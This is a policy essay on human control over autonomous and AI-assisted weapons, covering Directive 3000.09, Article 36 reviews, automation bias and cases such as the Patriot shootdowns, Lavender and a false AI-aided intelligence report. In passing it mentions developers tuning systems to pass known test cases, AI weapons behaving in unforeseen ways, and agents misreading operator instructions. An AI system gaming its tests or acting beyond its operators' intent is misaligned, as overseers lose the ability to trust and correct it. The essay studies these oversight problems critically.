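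| Duration | Stop after ten minutes | Is what we knew at launch still true? | Soldiers surrender in the second minute |
| Setting | Use only on the open sea | Would a mistake hit civilians? | A boat full of refugees sails past |

Tight limits also leave a commander fewer possible strikes to assess before launch.

Suppose a loitering munition attacks any truck of a certain shape inside a square box one kilometre wide. Civilian trucks of the same shape enter the box at random, two an hour on average. If the munition searches for t hours, the chance that at least one of them drives in is

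1 − e^(−2t)

The chance is about 10 per cent for a three-minute search and 63 per cent for a half-hour search. Doubling the width of the box quadruples its area. If traffic grows in proportion, the chance for a half-hour search rises to 98 per cent.

The formula assumes that trucks arrive independently of one another, but people fleeing a battle do not. Ten families may drive in within a minute on a road that was empty all week. The commander therefore needs both a short search and recent information about the road.

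Some limits are more reliable than others. A drone with fuel for ten minutes cannot search for longer than that, whatever its software does. A boundary set in software works only if the drone has accurate position data, so an enemy who sends it false satellite signals can cause it to leave the permitted area.

### The Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike

In 2024 a swarm of ten drones crashed into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI identified the targets within an area people selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

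If he is right, the choice of area was the main human judgment about who would die. Whoever drew the boundary had to be confident that everyone inside was a lawful target and would still be one when the drones arrived. Near a front line that civilians have left, it may be reasonable to assume that no civilians will be inside. But the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, and a boundary drawn beforehand cannot separate them from other soldiers.

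The evidence that software chose the targets is a statement by a drone maker with a commercial interest in the claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who is arguing for a treaty, does not say how large the area was, how long the drones could search, or what they could recognise. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the limits were adequate.

CSIS says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. This may be compatible with the Bakhmut account, because a single test doesn't amount to fielding and a drone can select a target without doing everything on that list. However, the CSIS paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is inconsistent with its earlier claim.

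In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, even though its operators had given it a narrow type of target, propane tanks at a gas station. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself using a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near where the civilians were sheltering. A limit on target type does not protect people along the flight path. Limiting the setting as well, for example by banning experimental drones near occupied buildings, might have saved the three civilians.

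Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that developers train such software on what a category of target looks like and never show it the actual object. Operators may therefore know that a drone recognises propane tanks in general, but not whether it will recognise the particular tanks being targeted.

### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

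Reviewers can learn much of what they need to know about a new bullet by examining it, including whether it causes needless suffering. The lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends much more on where people use it. The munition that searches for and attacks trucks might be lawful over a closed desert airfield and unlawful over a highway. A useful review therefore states the targets, areas, durations and settings for which the reviewers found the weapon lawful. Those conditions must reach the commander, who may be choosing a search area years later.

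Lawyers also need engineers' data to do this, because they cannot decide whether a weapon can distinguish civilian trucks from military ones without knowing how often it confuses them. Reviewers cannot use data to judge proportionality in advance, because the military advantage differs from attack to attack. At most, they can check that the weapon's limits leave that judgment to a person.

The treaty sets no procedure for these reviews, does not require states to publish the results, and creates no body to check them, so a state that wants a weapon decides for itself whether the weapon is lawful.

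The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own rules. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a preliminary legal review of autonomous weapons before formal development and a further legal review before fielding.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. It sets requirements that weapons must meet but, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out, does not prohibit any particular weapon. The best known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

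The directive does not define "appropriate". An American government paper from 2018 called it a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. That flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts tanks, but it gives reviewers no clear point at which a weapon fails review.

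A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories must also pass a senior review, which takes place in two stages:

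1. **Before formal development**, three officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing.
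2. **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. The three officials now need demonstrated results. Tests must have covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

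These checks mainly address performance and specification failures. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. An accurate strike on a building that the commander unlawfully chose to destroy would be neither a failure nor an unintended engagement under these definitions. The directive covers this norm failure separately, through the legal reviews and the duty of everyone who uses the weapon to obey the law of war.

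### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking incoming objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling their electronics

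They still need testing and an ordinary legal review. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons.

Which weapons belong to the first group depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Homing missiles that lock on after launch qualify as semi-autonomous if procedures maximize the chance that only targets chosen by a person are in view when the missile's seeker turns on. In effect, the target counts as chosen by a person, even though the missile finds it, because the search area is limited.

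The Zaporizhzhia drone could be exempt under this distinction if its operators picked one particular gas station and its tanks, because a person would then have selected the target. An American drone of the same kind might therefore avoid senior review, although it too could hit a building with nobody able to intervene.

CSIS argues that the directive should cover any software that selects targets and directs attacks on them without further human intervention, even when it runs far from the weapon. This follows from the directive's definition, which depends on the human role rather than the hardware. But the definition would not cover a decision-support system whose proposals a person approves, however hastily. A bill in the House of Representatives would address those systems separately by requiring Pentagon guidelines on AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions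 on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Congress has since passed a provision on notifying it of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

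Outsiders know very little about how the senior review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons with the outlet. Its *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon, or how much it delays useful ones.

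### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one. An earlier law requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

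Under the order, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but must also ensure that their AI is reliable and that people can monitor it and take corrective action. Whether the update weakens oversight depends on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent harm if it shortened testing. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. A test that covers only accidents would miss this danger, because the enemy would be looking for weaknesses the testers had overlooked.

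Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved a bill in June that would write the senior review into law. The bill would also make "appropriate" judgment more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's path to final passage uncertain. The Senate bill would also give testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

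Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Some of these weapons can already avoid the senior review if they defend bases or crews under human supervision.

### When a changed system needs another review

Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs another two-stage senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change also requires testing to confirm that critical safety features still work.

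The word "substantially" leaves room for small changes to add up. Suppose engineers update a drone ten times, and each update changes 2 per cent of its decisions. No single update looks substantial, but together they could change up to a fifth of what the reviewers approved. The Pentagon could prevent this by comparing each version with the one that passed review, not only with the version before it.

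Retesting is expensive because rare mistakes take many trials to find. Suppose reviewers want 95 per cent confidence that a weapon chooses a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 100. It has to get through about 300 independent trials without a single mistake, since a weapon that errs exactly once in 100 would do so only 5 per cent of the time:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If engineers retrain the software every week, and retraining could change its behaviour in any situation, the previous week's trials are weak evidence about the current version. A weapon that learns during a mission is even harder to test, because it can change between the last test and the attack.

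Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, and the directive calls for automated testing whenever feasible. But trials on a simulated road test the system only against the trucks, weather and enemy tricks that someone included.

Freezing the software would leave any known fault in the weapon and give the enemy time to exploit it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an AI system ready at deployment can later become "un-ready". It recommends governance throughout the system's life, including independent audits, a fallback or "kill switch", and ways for operators to report problems. When an urgent correction cannot wait for full trials, a force could tighten the limits on area and targets until the tests are complete.

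### Why good test results may not carry over

A weapon can do well in tests and badly in war even if its software makes mistakes at the same rate in both. Suppose the truck-hunting munition attacks 95 per cent of the military trucks it encounters and 2 per cent of the civilian ones. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 98 per cent of its attacks are on military trucks. On a highway with 50 civilian trucks for every military one, it attacks an average of 0.95 military trucks and one civilian truck for every 51 trucks it encounters, so more than half of its attacks are on civilian trucks.

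The error rates will probably change too. Trucks differ between countries, and an enemy who learns which shape the munition targets will disguise its vehicles. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only simulate tactics they can think of. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that machine-learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so the weapon itself may also behave in unexpected ways.

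CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in their own exercises now, because Russia learns from every engagement. Exercises provide more realistic evidence than a test range, and they do so without combat deaths. But they leave out frightened civilians and an opponent willing to hide among them.

Accuracy tests also tend to miss specification failures. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test for these failures in military AI agents that carry out operators' instructions. A panel of operators writes typical instructions, for example to redirect surveillance, authorise an attack or abort. Evaluators then check whether the agent's interpretation matches what the operators meant, including when an adversary has manipulated the context. The agency buying the system sets the minimum score for approval. The test would catch an agent that takes "clear the road" as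 permission to attack farmers, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that nobody on the panel thought of.

### Secret tests, tiered thresholds and named roles

A developer who knows the test cases can tune a system to pass them without making it any safer. One remedy is for independent auditors to test the system on cases the developer has not seen. A force could also set stricter pass marks for deployment in riskier settings and name the people who must check the results.

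Secret cases test more fairly how a system handles new situations, but they do not stay secret for long because the developer learns something about them from each result. Auditors therefore have to keep replacing them. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to challenge a case that the auditors have answered wrongly, and for proportionality the right answer may be open to dispute. An independent lawyer with access to the cases could settle such disputes without revealing them.

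Tiers make sense because the same error rate causes much more harm in some places than in others. A force might accept one wrong target in 100 for a weapon that attacks only missiles over the open sea, but reject that rate for a weapon used in a town. The exemptions for defensive weapons in Directive 3000.09 are already a crude form of tiering. Named roles make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else checked the results. But, as with tracing, naming a person helps little unless that person understands the weapon and has the authority to refuse it.

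People can also judge such controls by counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened in a past attack if one thing had been different. This can show how a control could have prevented a particular harm. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, the three civilians would have survived that attack if auditors had tested the drone near buildings, it had failed, the result had barred it from towns, and its operators had obeyed. But every step is an assumption, and the operators might have fired a less accurate rocket at the same gas station instead.

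A few such cases cannot show how often a control would work. Suppose reviewers studied eight attacks and concluded that the control would have prevented the harm in all of them. Even if the eight were a random sample, a control that works 69 per cent of the time would produce that result in about one in 20 such studies. Cases chosen because something went wrong are not a random sample, and they leave out useful weapons that the same control would have delayed. Auditors could get better evidence by scoring a group of weapons before field trials and then comparing the scores with the mistakes the weapons make.

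## Human approval and intervention during an attack

After a force has set limits and tested a weapon, someone may still have to approve a particular target or stop an attack that is about to hit the wrong one. Armed forces often present this person as their main safeguard. Global Security Review, for instance, cites US Army doctrine that makes commanders the final authority for approving targets and accepting risk. Having that authority does not ensure that a commander can tell a good target from a bad one in the time available.

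The person who releases a weapon may know very little about its target. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 blog post by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, describes an F-16 pilot assigned to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve the target before take-off. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. The bombs then steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound or assesses it legally.

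Ekelhof concludes that control over such a strike is spread across many people, so it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has it. That is a fair description of modern air forces, but spreading control works only if somebody in the chain checks the target. The pilot trusts the planners, who may be trusting software.

### What a person needs in order to judge an attack

Suppose targeting software proposes a house as a weapons store, and an officer has to approve or reject the strike. She needs five things.

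- **Time.** She has to read the evidence, notice what is missing and get an answer to at least one question.
- **Independent information.** If her screen shows only the material the software used, she can check whether the proposal follows from it, but not whether it is true.
- **An understanding of the system.** As with tracing, she mainly needs to know where it tends to fail, for example that it often mistakes bakeries for weapons stores because lorries visit both at night.
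- **Authority to refuse.** Her "no" has to end the matter, and not just send the file to a colleague who will say yes.
- **Freedom from penalty.** If she has to explain every refusal and no approval, she will learn to approve.

Officers should have the authority to refuse attacks on lawful targets as well as unlawful ones. Shany points out that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so the discretion to hold back is central to how the law restrains war.

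Extra time cannot make up for a lack of independent information. An officer who has an hour but can read only the software's own summary is hardly better off than one who has a minute. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who doubts that people checking an AI's work can catch every mistake.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asks Congress to require that a human operator approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgment. A law could set a minimum time fairly easily, but a rule that makes a junior officer feel safe refusing to approve a target would be much harder to write.

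### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, according to Military Times, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working at once would have about 29 minutes for each, but keeping twenty on duty in twelve-hour shifts would require forty teams.

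In 29 minutes, a team can compare a recent image with a map and call a lawyer, but it probably cannot send a drone to watch the building and wait for the result.

The real reviewers may have had much longer, because planners often prepare targets months before a war. But a target approved months ago needs to be reviewed again, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

More time helps only if reviewers use it to find mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 30 of those but approve all 900 correct ones. The force then carries out 970 strikes, of which 7.2 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. The review is worth doing because it prevents 30 mistaken strikes, but a person still approves each of the other 70.

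If the reviewers caught 90 per cent of 100 errors, only ten would pass. A commander therefore learns much more from the catch rate than from knowing that a person approves every strike.

The approval rate can show that recommendations were reviewed badly, but not that they were reviewed well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers reject only 20, they have approved at least 80 wrong ones. If they reject 100, they may still have rejected correct recommendations and approved wrong ones.

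### Experiments on automation bias

Following a machine that is nearly always right is sensible, so experiments on automation bias look at what people do when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Some had only instruments, while others also had a computer aid that usually flagged events correctly. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it about two times in three.

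The students had accurate instruments in front of them throughout. An officer needs independent information, but this result suggests she may not look at it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

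If that pattern holds in armed forces, a half-day course on AI could make officers worse at catching its mistakes. Whether it holds is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public, nobody's life depended on their answers, and they took part before armed forces began using today's language models. A better test would give trained targeting officers current software and files with known mistakes.

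Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), cites a 2017 study by Verdiesen in which military personnel in particular tended to see autonomous weapons as having a mind and agency of their own. Schwarz connects this with Sharkey's distinction between deliberative reasoning, which is slow and suits weighty choices, and automatic reasoning, which is quick, ignores missing evidence and fits fragments into a familiar story. People fall back on automatic reasoning when a machine works fast, which is when a targeting officer is under the most pressure.

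### Vigilance and the Patriot shootdowns

People who supervise an automatic system can also lose vigilance, because most of the time nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Loss of vigilance differs from automation bias, because a watcher who does not trust the machine at all may still fail to notice a change.

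During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and fired, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later reported that allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights while the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. At that ratio, even excellent software produces many false alarms. If it mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would point at a friendly aircraft.

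The operators therefore needed to be suspicious of each alarm, even after long periods when nothing had required their attention. But according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring a system for long periods and then intervening suddenly.

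Poor vigilance was only part of the problem. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so even an alert crew might have fired. But the British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A habit of waiting might have saved two lives that day, but it could have gotten the crew killed if the target had been a real missile.

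### Lavender

The best-known account of approval turning into a formality is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described to him Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army accepted the program after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

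If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Confirming that a target is male would reveal that the program had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man because he had the same name as a fighter or had taken over a fighter's old telephone.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

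The two sides contradict each other about what the program did, and outsiders cannot check either version. They may both be right about the quality of the review, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Logs could settle the matter by showing how long each officer had a file open, which sources the officer consulted and how often the officer refused approval.

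The account also complicates a distinction that many officers rely on, between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and AI that controls it. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that this is the critical difference. Formally, Lavender only supported the people who approved its targets. But if Abraham's sources are right, human approval added so little that the program controlled the choice of target in practice.

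### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI error can affect a military operation even when no targeting software is involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American armed forces that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, but the analyst who had used AI to prepare it had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

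American forces prepared to board the ship. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites CNN's report that military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake, and that one source believed it "almost started a war".

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. An officer who later reads the finished report may see even less. Each further approval can then make the claim seem more certain, even though nobody has checked the cargo again.

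Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That goes further than the known facts, since Keating also acknowledges that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI. The analyst may have overlooked evidence against the AI's answer, or may have had none. It is also unclear how the error was discovered. Someone may have questioned the report, which would be a success for human review, or new information may have arrived by chance.

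Two days before the story appeared, witnesses raised similar worries at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI, because AI is doing more to identify targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

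Some campaigners no longer trust human approval as a safeguard. In June 2026, more than 200 groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports their view that a human in the loop risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale. The 20-second reviews in Abraham's account fit that description, but they are weaker evidence against human review in general, because a force could give its reviewers more time.

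### Schwarz on the erosion of moral judgment

Schwarz thinks the damage goes deeper than a shortage of time. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool, and argues that people who work inside a fast digital system gradually adopt its way of seeing a situation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make a moral decision, people must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee what will happen, and reach the decision by their own reasoning. Schwarz takes these conditions from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory also underlies tracking and tracing.
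2. AI targeting systems undermine each condition. They encourage automatic reasoning, hide how they reach their conclusions, and act or demand action faster than a person can deliberate.
3. Training would help if the system stayed the same, but frequent software updates prevent operators from forming a reliable picture of what it does.
4. People who keep approving such a system's suggestions therefore lose practice in moral judgment, and the capacity itself wastes away.

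An example from Schwarz illustrates the second step. Suppose an order to kill would put people with darker skin at greater risk. The operator may know enough about a commander's background and prejudices to challenge the order, but she may not see the same bias in a recommendation from software trained on unbalanced data.

Evidence on automation bias supports the second step fairly well. The last step is a prediction about what happens to people over years, and Schwarz offers no measurements for it. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI in some examinations, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study could not rule out other causes for the drop. Spotting a growth is also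 a skill of perception, and the ability to judge whether thirty deaths are excessive may not fade in the same way.

An armed force could test the claim by having officers judge the same kinds of difficult cases without software before they start a targeting job and again a year later. It could then compare their results with those of officers in other posts. The comparison would matter because war can dull people's moral sense even if they don't use the software.

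*AI-powered Weapons Depersonalise the Violence* (2024), an IPS interview with the researcher Sophia Goodfriend, raises the related but more immediate worry, stated in its full title, that this depersonalisation makes it easier for the military to approve more destruction. Such an effect could begin on an officer's first day and end when she leaves the screen, whereas the erosion Schwarz describes would also affect decisions she makes without a machine.

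Schwarz values the demand for meaningful human control as a legal minimum that slows the drift towards full autonomy, but she doubts that it can secure real moral agency. If she is right, armed forces should have officers make some targeting decisions without software, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

### When human approval makes the result worse

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) argues that even conscientious approval can do harm, with ship defence as a leading example. Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. The crew has 67 seconds to respond, or 17 seconds per missile if four arrive together. A last-ditch gun with a range of two kilometres has less than seven seconds to work, so taking ten seconds to approve the shot has the same effect as deciding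 not to fire.

Few people would insist that a person approve each shot a ship fires in response to a threat. Instead, a commander decides earlier how the ship will respond. On ships with Aegis, an American system that can track and engage more than 100 targets, the commander selects a "doctrine" for each kind of threat, which determines whether the system can fire by itself or needs a person to act. Choosing a doctrine is similar to setting limits before a launch.

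A human decision at the last moment does not always prevent a mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning American F/A-18s for enemy missiles over the Red Sea. The ship fired at two of the jets within about a minute, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. One missile hit its target, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

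Intervention then came too late to affect the outcome. A legal officer with the carrier group noticed that a supposed missile carried the blue marking of a friendly aircraft, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second jet survived because the shot narrowly missed it.

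The case supports Davidovic's doubts about human control, but it does not show that a machine would have done better. A fully automatic system with the same false identification would also have fired, and it might have attacked the third jet as well, which the crew had treated as a possible threat but did not attack.

Davidovic argues that safety is the main reason for keeping a human in the loop, so that reason disappears if a weapon works as well or better without one. Whether it does depends on what counts as working well. If testers score a weapon only against its target list, a human reviewer who stops strikes on apartment houses listed by mistake will look like a source of error.

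Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between using a description to choose one enemy soldier and letting a machine search an area and attack anyone who fits that description, provided that the information is equally good. Asaro and other supporters of the dignity argument would disagree. Equally good information is also hard to get, because information about one soldier has to stay accurate for only a few seconds, while a description used to search an area, as near Bakhmut, has to stay accurate for the whole search.

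The argument is strongest in its original setting, where the incoming objects are fast, few other things look like them, and delay may kill the crew. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts a serious case for autonomy where speed matters, but warns that armed forces now propose to extend it from air defence to ground operations and cities. In a city, a possible target such as a parked lorry rarely threatens anyone within seven seconds, so speed is a weaker reason for autonomy there.

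### Slower tempo, written reasons, second reviewers and better displays

Slowing down is the most obvious remedy, and it can be limited to fixed targets such as bridges, since a rocket launcher may drive away in ten minutes. If 800 of 1,000 targets are fixed and can wait four more days, the twenty teams can spend about 144 minutes on each of the 200 urgent targets on the first day, and the same on each of the others over the next four. But the delay gives the enemy four days to move whatever is inside the targeted buildings, and a commander may reasonably refuse to allow that. Extra time also achieves little if the officer spends it rereading the same file.

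A force can also make officers justify each approval in writing. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But after a hundred approvals, many officers will paste in the same justification, and officers who use a language model can submit a different one each time without thinking about the target.

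A judgment is harder to fake if the officer must make it before seeing the software's advice. She could look at the image, record what she thinks the building is, and only then see the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs of this kind on civilian tasks. They reduced over-reliance on the AI's advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Officers under pressure will probably dislike them too and look for ways around them.

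How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two work independently and stay attentive. If each independently catches 30 per cent of errors, the number that get through in every 100 falls from 70 to 49. If both read the same file and make the same mistakes, it stays at 70. If each relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and independently catches only 15 per cent, about 72 get through, compared with 70 for a single attentive reviewer. The second reviewer should therefore see evidence from a different source and should not know what the first decided.

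Better displays can help when they show people something they would otherwise have to work out. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. The display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive readings during a fight. A better display for a targeting officer would prominently show the date of the newest image and list what nobody has checked.

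But designers can make a display more persuasive without making it more informative. Davidovic describes developers who test a weapon with its operators and, when they perform badly together, adjust the screen or the training until the operators accept the "right" answer. She imagines testers who keep distrusting the software's correct identifications because something nearby looks like a school bus. Once the developers remove the distracting image, the testers agree with the software more often and the results improve.

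Suppose 900 of 1,000 test targets are valid. With the bus-like object on screen, operators approve 800 of the valid targets and reject 50 of the 100 invalid ones, so 85 per cent of their decisions are correct. Without it, they approve 890 valid targets but reject only 20 invalid ones. Their accuracy rises to 91 per cent, but the number of invalid targets they approve also rises, from 50 to 80. Testers need to report wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, or they may reward a design that removes the operators' reasons for doubt.

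None of these remedies is worth much unless it raises the catch rate, the share of false targets that officers catch, in actual use. Airports measure something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. A force could add known false targets to the officers' queue in the same way, with a reliable block to keep them from ever reaching a weapon. If officers caught 18 of 60, their catch rate would be around 30 per cent. The planted errors would also help keep officers alert, because errors would no longer be rare.

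To learn how reviewers perform on real targets, a force needs records of which recommendations came from software, but it may not have them. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

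## Reviewing harm and correcting the system afterwards

When nobody stops a mistaken attack in time, a force can still try to prevent the next one. To do that, it has to detect the harm, establish the cause, decide which kind of failure it was, change something, and check that the change worked. It will not look for the cause if it never learns that it hit a school, and it will change the wrong thing if it misidentifies the cause.

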